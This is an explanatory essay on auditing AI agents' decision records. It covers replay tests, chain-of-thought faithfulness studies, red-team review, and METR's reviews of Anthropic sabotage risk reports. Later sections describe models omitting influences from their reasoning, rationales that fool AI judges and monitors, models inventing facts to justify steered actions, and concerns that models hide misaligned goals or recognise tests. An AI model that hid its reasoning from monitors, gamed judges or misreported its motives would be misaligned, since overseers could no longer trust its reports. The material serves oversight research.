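American courts reviewing government agencies have had to decide how much justification is enough. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had approved a company's reorganisation but penalised its managers for buying shares while the plan was pending. The SEC based the penalty on principles of fairness that courts had developed, and the Court found that those principles didn't support the penalty. The SEC might have been able to justify the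 same order on other grounds, but the Court considered only the grounds that the record showed the SEC had acted on.

The SEC then reconsidered the case, gave a new rationale and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court let the order stand. An agency may therefore replace a bad reason with a better one, but only by deciding again. Its lawyers can't supply the new reason in court. Under the same rule, the firm in the supplier example couldn't defend the original order by pointing out that A failed a safety inspection the agent didn't know about, but it could cite the inspection in a new decision.

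Chenery concerns reasons given after a decision, but in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) the official reason was on file from the start. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Other evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that adding the question could have been a reasonable choice on the evidence before him, but it sent the decision back because a majority found that the stated reason was contrived.

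The Court held that judges shouldn't reject an official's stated reason merely because there may also have been unstated ones, and that they should look behind the record only in unusual cases. In the supplier example, a partial reason would survive review but a pretext wouldn't. The history of the request revealed the pretext in Ross's case, which a judge who had read only his memo would have had little reason to suspect.

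These rules bind federal agencies, not a firm that buys machine parts, but they show that a legal system can place great weight on justification without accepting every good argument for the outcome. For some decisions, the only question is what caused them. If a lender's agent rejects an applicant because of their ethnicity and records "income too low", the applicant's income may really be low, but that doesn't answer a complaint of discrimination.

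### Why a justified decision doesn't predict the next one

Even a sound justification for one order is a poor guide to the next. Two purchasing agents might each place 400 orders in a year. One compares delivery histories and picks the most punctual supplier, while the other picks the first supplier listed in the quote tool. All year, the tool lists the most punctual supplier first, so both agents place the same 400 orders and record the same delivery-related reasons. An auditor could find all 800 orders justified.

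Then somebody changes the tool to list suppliers alphabetically. The agent that compares histories still orders from B, but the other agent switches to A. That agent's next record might read "A is 500 euros cheaper", which is true and an acceptable reason under the policy. The firm notices the change in behaviour when parts start arriving late, but an auditor who reviews the orders one at a time may never notice it, because the new order is as easy to defend as the old ones.

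If a policy accepts a low price as a reason for choosing option A and punctuality as a reason for choosing option B, an agent can justify either choice, whatever caused it. The more reasons a policy permits, the less an auditor can infer about an agent's future behaviour from the fact that it always gives a permitted reason.

To settle a dispute over last month's order, the firm may only need to know that the purchase was defensible. To decide whether to let the agent place the next 400 orders without supervision, it needs to know what determines the agent's choices. It could start by giving the agent the same two quotes in reverse order to see whether its choice changes.

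## Testing whether an AI's recorded reasoning drove its decision

A stated reason implies something about how the agent would behave on other inputs. If the agent says it chose B because A delivers late, it should choose B less often when the evidence of late delivery is removed. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats models' descriptions of themselves as claims that should match what the models do elsewhere. The firm can check such a claim by replay, which means running the agent again from the stored state of a past decision, either unchanged or with one thing altered.

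### Replaying the supplier decision

Suppose the firm replays the order 300 times, in three sets of 100 runs. The figures are constructed.

| What the agent reads | Runs that chose B |
|---|---|
| The original input, with B's quote first | 92 of 100 |
| The same input without the evidence that A delivers late | 88 of 100 |
| The original input with A's quote first | 31 of 100 |

Removing the evidence lowered B's share by 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and swapping the quotes lowered it by 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Two sets of 100 runs will usually differ a little by chance. If p and q are the shares in the two sets, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

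1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100)

This comes to 0.08 for the evidence and 0.11 for the list order. List order clearly affected the decision, but the stated reason had no clear effect.

The firm can't conclude that lateness had no effect, because the true difference could be from about −0.04 to 0.12. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.02 would take about 1,700 runs per set.

B's position may also have hidden an effect of late deliveries, just as the preferred-supplier list could hide one in the earlier example. The agent still chose B in 31 runs when A was first and cheaper, and late deliveries might explain those choices. A fourth set of runs could put A first and remove the evidence about late deliveries. If the agent then chose B in only 5 runs instead of 31, the firm would know that the evidence does influence the agent, at least when B isn't at the top of the list.

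All of this concerns one purchase. To learn whether list order drives the agent's purchases in general, the firm would have to replay a sample of others.

### Why replay gives a distribution

The 100 unchanged runs started from identical text, yet eight ended with an order from A. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token.

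Even temperature 0 doesn't make a hosted model repeatable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change that order. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that token then affects the rest of the text. Some current frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. A model that a firm runs itself does replay exactly if it handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed, the starting value for its random numbers. But an exact replay only reproduces the agent's original order from B, so the firm would still need to vary the seed to estimate how often the agent chooses B.

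Hosted models also change over time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee exact replay for them, because rerunning a prompt a month later is a new experiment. *Pollard* (2026) describes reruns on hosted models in much the same way.

Replay therefore estimates how the agent tends to choose in a given situation, but it can't show what happened in the original run. Suppose the random factors in each run stay the same when the firm swaps the quotes. With B first, 92 of the 100 runs choose B. With A first, 69 choose A. Between 61 and 69 runs must therefore choose B when B is first and A when A is first. This means that 66% to 75% of the 92 purchases from B would have gone to A if the tool had returned the quotes in the opposite order. List order probably made the difference to the original purchase, but that purchase could have been one of the others,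 and more runs wouldn't settle it.

### What a record must preserve for replay

The three sets of runs were possible only if the firm had kept, or could still get, four things:

- the exact context: every instruction, tool definition, message and tool result, in the order the agent received them
- the versions of the model and the tools
- the sampling settings, such as temperature and any seed
- access to the same model

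A reviewer couldn't accurately rebuild the agent's input from the supplier record. It lists A before B, although the quote tool returned B first. A reviewer who relied on it would put A first, see the agent choose B in only 31 of 100 runs, and conclude that the original choice of B was a fluke. The record also lists two price quotes as the only information available, so the reviewer wouldn't know which message about late deliveries to remove.

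A replay needs the stored tool results because live data may have changed since the decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that running an agent against a live tool with new data tests something different from running it against a frozen response. If A has since cut its price, fresh quotes could change the agent's choice for a reason unrelated to the original decision. The replay also has to intercept calls to the order tool, or the agent will place a real order for 300 machine parts.

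*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a check that a firm can make without running anything. For each recorded decision, the check looks for six preconditions, returns "possible", "degraded" or "impossible", and lists what is missing. The preconditions cover the items above, plus the permissions and policies in force and a specification of what any monitor could see. A firm can alter a condition in a replay only if that condition was recorded. For example, to test whether a higher spending limit would have changed the order, the firm would need a record of the original limit.

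Restoring every declared setting may still not reproduce a run exactly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, and executed the same code again, so the model's own randomness can't explain any differences. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of this 26-run gap was due to printed output. When they compared only the database and test results, the gap shrank to four runs, with one further case unknown. In four runs, the outputs and verdicts matched but the stored state differed, which could matter if the agent's next step depended on that state.

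*NovaFabric*'s replay recorder has an experimental mode for altering a run, but a changed tool result appears only in the output file and doesn't reach the agent. A firm couldn't use that mode to show the agent the two quotes swapped.

Access to the model depends on the provider, however good the record is. A provider can retire a version or withhold it, as OpenAI did with the model METR wanted to query. A firm that expects disputes could negotiate access for as long as it keeps its transcripts, or use a model it can run itself.

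### Planting a hint

The firm swapped the quotes to test a factor it already suspected. Researchers have used the same approach on a much larger scale, adding a factor to the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

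Young extended that design to 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 academic questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied widely by type of hint. It was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion and only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

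The most important result for decision records comes from a separate keyword search, which found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, though a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a harness that saves only the final answer will often lose the acknowledgement an auditor needs.

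The exact rates depend on how cases are classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance.

Even a model that acknowledges every planted hint in a test may not mention other influences on its decisions, such as the order of a supplier list. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

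### Editing or swapping the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the model's written reasoning, rather than its input as in hint tests, then let it continue from there to see whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect varied substantially between tasks.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step and having it continue from there. Khanzadeh then used a second model to check whether the new answer meant the same as the original. The answer stayed the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, Khanzadeh changed the step to a denial that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached its original conclusion.

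Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater", but the paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. An agent that catches a planted error may be using its reasoning well. The numbers are also hard to trust, because the paper describes a dataset of 500 queries but reports an audit of 30 traces. The three percentages can't all come from 30 traces, since a result of 96% alone would require at least 23 traces.

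In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a small task in which the correct action can be worked out exactly. The agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. A background process occasionally announces that it has switched a file's lock, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. Reasoning before each command helped a lot. With it, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in about 2% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 23% without it.

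They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The model wrote reasoning for each history, and the researchers swapped the two texts. With the reasoning written for the locked history, neither model moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked history, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, even though the history in the prompt showed it was locked. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the history, the agent's decision about moving the file changed in at most two pairs.

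This is strong evidence that reasoning text can determine an action. A replay therefore has to start before the agent writes any reasoning. If the firm removes the evidence about A but leaves the agent's original reasoning in the context, the agent may just follow that reasoning and order from B again.

Editing too little of the reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. They think the agent follows the conclusions and plan in the text. A reviewer who changed "A often delivers late" to "A is punctual" but left "so I will order from B" might therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its reasoning.

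In a harder version of the experiment, where the file's lock had changed once since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both models come from the same developer, and the experiments tested only single decisions in a very small environment. A swap also can't show why a model wrote its reasoning. For example, B's position in the list could lead the purchasing agent to write an argument for B, which it then follows faithfully.

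### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Cutting out part of a model's reasoning removes content and also disrupts the format the model normally uses, so a change in the decision could come from either. Mendi and Bent tried to separate these effects using Qwen3-8B as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent.

Cutting the model's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length changed 40.3%. The first result is therefore not good evidence that the model needed the missing half. Without reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasons. Disrupting the format of the reasoning pushed the model back toward speaking by default.

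Mendi and Bent therefore compare the two conditions with each other. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. The content's effect is modest but statistically reliable for the original model. When they trained the model further, the same measure ranged from −7 to +11 points across three training runs that differed only in their random seed. A result for one version of a firm's agent may therefore not apply to the next.

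Filler gave a clearer result in the file-locking task. On 400 saved prompts, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with one dot for each token. The model broke the rule in 47% of its attempts with the dots, about the same as with no reasoning, and in 6% with its own reasoning. The difference between the two tasks is a good reason to run the control every time. If the purchasing agent tends to take the first supplier when it can't reason properly, deleting its reasoning could change many orders even if the deleted text had never influenced its choices.

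### Reading the model's internal states

The experiments described so far use only the model's input and output text. Researchers with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used activations to ask whether a model has already chosen an action before it starts to reason.

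One study tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks in which a model must decide whether to call a tool. It trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the models' activations just before the first reasoning token. Given one case in which the model later called a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. Its early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

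To test whether this signal in the model's activations influenced its decision to call a tool, researchers calculated the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations in 100 cases and subtracted it in another 100. At the largest multiple, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Adding a signal from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

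The altered models often produced reasons for the action they had been pushed into. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the researchers changed its activations, it reasoned that the right response was to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges compared such responses with the originals. On one benchmark, they agreed about 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of those, they found that it had mainly invented facts, values or user intentions to support the call. An auditor who read only the explanation could not tell that the changed activations had caused the decision.

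These experiments don't show that models always decide before they reason. The researchers kept the added signal on while the model wrote its reasoning, so the signal could have affected the decision by changing the reasoning as well as directly. An early prediction may also succeed only because the question is easy. If no tool fits the request, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model won't call one. Mendi and Bent checked for this in their speaking task. Before Qwen3-8B reasoned, their probe scored 0.664 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a classifier that read only the conversation scored 0.631. The probe reached 0.976 only at the end of the reasoning, which suggests that the model decided late. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues include no comparison with a text-only classifier.

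A signal that a probe can read may also have little effect on behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared editing agents' reasoning text in a grid world with editing an internal signal that predicted how decisive the agents were. Editing the text strongly redirected their preferred actions, while editing the signal had much less effect. Few purchasing firms could edit such a signal in a hosted model, because they don't have its activations.

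### Tracing an action to earlier text

A firm with only a transcript can look for the passage that an action was based on. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this without running the original model. The reviewer asks a specific question, because one action can have several sources. If an airline's AI agent cancels a booking, the policy that allowed the cancellation and the message that contained the booking number are probably in different parts of the transcript.

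Three small open models each process the transcript and compare the action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question. For each model, the system ranks the earlier steps by how sensitive that comparison is to them, giving more weight to steps related to the reviewer's question. If the rankings differ on the top step, another language model chooses among the leading candidates.

The researchers tested the approach on a new benchmark of 1,396 audit questions. Their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, so it would still send a reviewer to the wrong passage in more than a third of cases. The best frontier model they tried found the right source 60.4% of the time, and their system took about 30% less time than the fastest frontier model.

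The researchers state that the method traces the visible history behind an action, not the causes inside the model. For the supplier order, it might find the message reporting that A was late in March, which would help a reviewer check the claim. It would be much less likely to expose the effect of list order, because the transcript contains no instruction to choose the first supplier.

### How the results fit together

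In some of these experiments, reasoning controls what a model does, and in others the model leaves out what influenced it. Both can be true of the same decision, since an answer can depend on reasoning that omits something important from the prompt (*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, 2026). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats dependence and completeness as separate requirements. Swapping the reasoning tests whether the action depends on it, and planting a hint tests whether the reasoning is complete.

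The purchasing agent could read B's quote first and, as a result, look for points in B's favour. It could then remember that A was late, write an argument based on that, and order from B because of the argument. Replacing the argument would change which supplier it chose, and so would putting A's quote first, but the argument never mentions which quote the agent read first.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found evidence that a hint could change a model's answer through its reasoning even when the model didn't mention the hint. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned a larger share of hints when given more computation, as much as 90% in some settings. They conclude that leaving out a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful.

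This is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring to an auditor. If an unmentioned discount from B's salesman influenced the decision, the firm would have much the same problem whether the discount acted through the reasoning or bypassed it.

How much a model depends on its reasoning also varies with the task. *Project Ariadne*'s agent was far more sensitive to edits to its reasoning in mathematics than in general knowledge, though that evidence is weak. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which answers depended more on the reasoning when the problem needed more computation and when the model had been trained to reason. Larger models without that training tended to answer without relying on their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links how much reasoning affects the answer to the task's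 difficulty. A model can probably compare two quotes without writing anything down, so its stated reasons may matter less there than in a tender with thirty suppliers and a page of penalty clauses. A firm should test its agent on orders about as difficult as those it wants to audit.

### What unfaithful reasoning can still reveal

Young reports that Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring as long as it correlates with the behaviour a monitor is looking for, even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation. Mouseli and Moayedi's 2026 swap experiments add some support, because reasoning that determines an action should help a reader predict it, but they didn't test monitoring.

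Suppose an agent places 400 orders and a salesman's offer influences 100 of them. The agent mentions the offer in 40% of those cases, about the lowest rate in Young's study, and never mentions it when it has no influence. A reviewer who reads all the reasoning will find 40 admissions, more than enough to uncover the problem. The other 360 records don't mention the offer, but it influenced 60 of those orders. An order whose record contains no admission therefore still has a one in six chance of having been influenced, compared with one in four for all orders.

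The admission rate may also be lower for newer models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models'. When a record contains no admission, a reviewer has to work out what else might have influenced the decision and look for evidence of it elsewhere.

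## Red-teaming a decision through its record

The order from B complied with the firm's policy but could still have been a bad order. If the firm didn't need the part for another two months, the agent spent 500 euros to avoid a harmless delay, and no rule forbids that. A firm can't write a rule against every poor choice, so an auditor can find a whole year of orders compliant without learning whether they were sensible.

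Unlike an auditor, who can stop once the order has met each requirement, a red-teamer has no set stopping point. Someone else has to decide whether the red-teamer's argument for A is good enough to change anything.

### The fields an adversarial reviewer needs

An audit needs whatever fields the policy mentions. Adversarial review needs several that an auditor can often ignore.

| Field | What a reviewer can argue from it | What the supplier record contains |
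|---|---|---|
| Options rejected, and why | The agent dismissed a better option or never looked for one | A and its price, but no third option |
| Evidence against the choice | The agent knew of a drawback and gave it too little weight | Nothing |
| Assumptions | The choice depends on something false or unchecked | Nothing stated |
| Uncertainty | The forecast is too confident, or the choice is poor even if the forecast is right | 90% for B, no figure for A |
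| What would have reversed the decision | The reversing condition was already true, or nothing could have changed the choice | Nothing |

The last field saves a reviewer the most work. If the agent had written "I would order from A if it had delivered at least four of its last five orders on time", a reviewer could look up five delivery dates to see whether A met that condition. Human authors also leave this out. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR criticizes a long safety argument for not making clear which pieces of evidence are critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they turned out differently.

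The model has to write most of these fields itself, so they may not give the real reasons for its choice. A red-teamer can still check a stated assumption, whether or not the model relied on it.

### Reviewing the supplier order in five steps

First, the reviewer judges the case before reading the rationale. Someone else hides the action, the reason and the forecast, so the reviewer sees only two suppliers, their prices and a note that the quotes were the only information available. Almost anyone would pick A, the cheaper supplier. The reviewer records their choice and lists what they would want to know before paying more, such as delivery histories and the date the firm needs the part.

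Next, they read the rationale and work out what must be true for it to justify the order. "A often delivers late" justifies paying 500 euros more only if A is likely to be late this time, B is more punctual, a late part would cost the firm a lot, and no cheaper remedy was available.

The third step is to attack the weakest assumption, meaning one that has little support and would reverse the decision if it were false. The cost of a late part is a good candidate, because the record doesn't mention it. Let L be that cost, and let a and b be the chances that A and B deliver on time. Paying 500 euros more for B lowers the firm's expected cost only if

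(b − a) × L > 500

The agent put b at 0.9. The reviewer can then work out how expensive a late part has to be for different values of a.

| A's chance of delivering on time | A late part must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5,000 euros |
| 70% | 2,500 euros |
| 50% | 1,250 euros |
| 0% | about 556 euros |

If A is late on one order in five, which many buyers would call "often", ordering from B makes sense only if a late part costs more than 5,000 euros. If a late part costs less than about 556 euros, B is too expensive even if A is always late. The calculation assumes that all delays cost the same and that the firm cares only about its average cost. A firm that would lose its biggest customer over one late machine could reasonably pay more for B.

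In the fourth step, the reviewer makes the strongest case for ordering from A. Choosing A certainly saves 500 euros, while the benefit of choosing B is only probable. If A's late deliveries all happened during a port strike, they are weak evidence that an order placed after the strike would be late. The firm could also have asked A for a penalty clause, which might have secured on-time delivery for much less than 500 euros.

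Finally, before looking for evidence, the reviewer states what evidence would decide the question. Here it would be both suppliers' delivery dates for the past year, the date the firm needed the part, and the cost of a delay. The reviewer could commit to dropping the objection if fewer than 70% of A's deliveries were on time and a late part costs over 2,500 euros.

The supplier record supports the first two steps fairly well. In the third, the reviewer can write the formula but can't calculate the result, because the record contains neither A's punctuality nor the cost of a delay. In the fourth, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent considered a penalty clause and rejected it for a good reason. The reviewer can therefore conclude that the record doesn't justify the order, but not that the order was a mistake. With only an event log showing an order to B, the review would end at the first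 step, because there would be no alternative to judge.

A thin record also makes it easier for a reviewer to invent objections, because it contains fewer facts that could refute a story in which the rejected option was the better choice. It helps to require every objection to cite either an entry in the record or a specific missing field.

### Do structured challenge techniques work?

Several steps in this procedure resemble techniques that businesses and intelligence agencies already teach. The evidence that these techniques work is weaker than their popularity suggests, and most of it concerns people reviewing plans or intelligence, not AI decisions.

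One popular technique is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, and credited Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Their paper, *Back to the Future*, supports a narrower claim. It separated the effect of placing an event in the past or future from the effect of treating it as certain, which earlier work had confused. People wrote longer explanations with a higher proportion of concrete events when they treated the outcome as certain, while the time frame by itself had little effect. The study counted and classified the reasons people gave but didn't test whether they were correct.

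Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic using different methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or only criticising it. That helps if people start out overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether they had become better at telling a good plan from a bad one. A red-teamer can still use the easy part of the idea, which is to begin with "this order was a mistake; why?" rather than "could this order have been a mistake?"

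Research on dissent bears on who should make the case for A. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate, in each of the three ways they tested. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

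Assigned criticism still seems to be better than none. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that a devil's advocate's critique led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. A firm can also get sincere dissent with fairly little effort by having several people judge the case before they read the rationale, then asking anyone who picked A to write the argument for it. An AI model instructed to argue for A is closer to an assigned devil's advocate, although we can't tell from these experiments whether people react to it the same way.

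The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the most elaborate of the three techniques. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In the supplier case, two late deliveries in March are consistent with both "A is unreliable" and "the port strike delayed everybody", so they don't help the analyst choose between them. On-time deliveries by other suppliers through the same port would be evidence against the strike explanation.

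Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been disappointing. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience as analysts.

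Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with untrained colleagues. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate overall. A simpler method did better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged several analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. For the supplier order, the firm would probably learn more by asking five reviewers separately how likely A was to be late and averaging their answers than by having one reviewer fill in a large grid.

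### Whether a persuasive rationale misleads the reviewer

The procedure hides the rationale at first because a convincing explanation can make people accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI's recommendations for classifying reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. They did not make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's confidence did.

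Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that force people to think for themselves, including one that asks for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers who are allowed to choose how they work may skip making their own decision first.

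Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, mostly on mazes, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to check. A rationale that reads "A delivered 6 of its last 10 orders on time; see the delivery log" helps a reviewer in this way, while "A often delivers late" gives the reviewer little to check.

AI reviewers can also be misled by the reasoning in a record. *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa et al., 2026) rewrote the reasoning of web-browsing agents in 800 transcripts but left their actions and the results unchanged. This change alone raised the rate at which AI judges accepted failed tasks as successes by up to 90%. Better instructions and more computation for the judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

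*CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav and colleagues, 2025) tested AI monitors that looked for sabotage in an agent's work. Reading the agent's reasoning helped them catch subtle sabotage that they missed when they saw only its actions. In more obvious cases, however, the reasoning contained plausible excuses and made detection worse. The best monitor scored the reasoning and the actions separately and combined the scores. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer's first judgement on file after they have read the rationale. If the reviewer then switches from A to B, somebody can ask which fact changed their mind.

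### When the record argues for releasing a model

AI companies also write records to argue for much larger decisions. In its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic argues that releasing a model carries little risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged this risk to be very low, but not fully negligible, for the company's models of summer 2025. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed that report and several of its successors.

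In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted the report's conclusions but disputed the reasoning behind them. It objected that the report didn't define "complex" precisely enough, and that a model might have bad intentions without writing them down, especially if its training had discouraged it from doing so. A clean chain of thought would then be weaker evidence of good intentions than Anthropic assumed.

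The review of the next model's record, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, was harsher. It objects mainly that the model may have recognised that it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative, and that Anthropic's report contained little evidence for an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, and METR marked its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain".

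#### A survey with no positive answers

The main evidence on the model's limits was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed it could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in another Anthropic document that three employees had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but didn't know enough about it to say how much.

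There may be an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous question. But if Anthropic followed up only with the people who had said yes, the count could only go down. The risk report gave only the final zero, so a reader with no other source had no basis for challenging it. The record should have included both sets of answers and the reason each person gave for changing theirs.

A related problem came up in a separate Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research. METR (2026) found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low after seeing later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes Anthropic's expected revisions into account but still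 objects that the argument does not account for a large speed-up in research before full automation.

#### What the reviews changed

A question about an assumption had the clearest effect. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. No reader of the original draft could have found this error, because the evidence was inside the company.

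The number of objections also fell. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 minor and 3 significant, though some of those were new. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR removed 6 minor and 2 significant issues. These counts are a rough measure, because a company can resolve an objection either by adding evidence or by dropping the claim. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can at least see which objections disappeared.

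Anthropic's private answers didn't always make METR more confident. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks was flawed, and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered flaws in the other experiments. A good red-teamer should react the same way to a correction that favours the author.

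#### What the reviewers and the public couldn't see

In 2025, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. It wanted to interview staff to check the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one person by the time it published. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It didn't, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't know how often a company has used such a right.

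Reviewers' access varied even between sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

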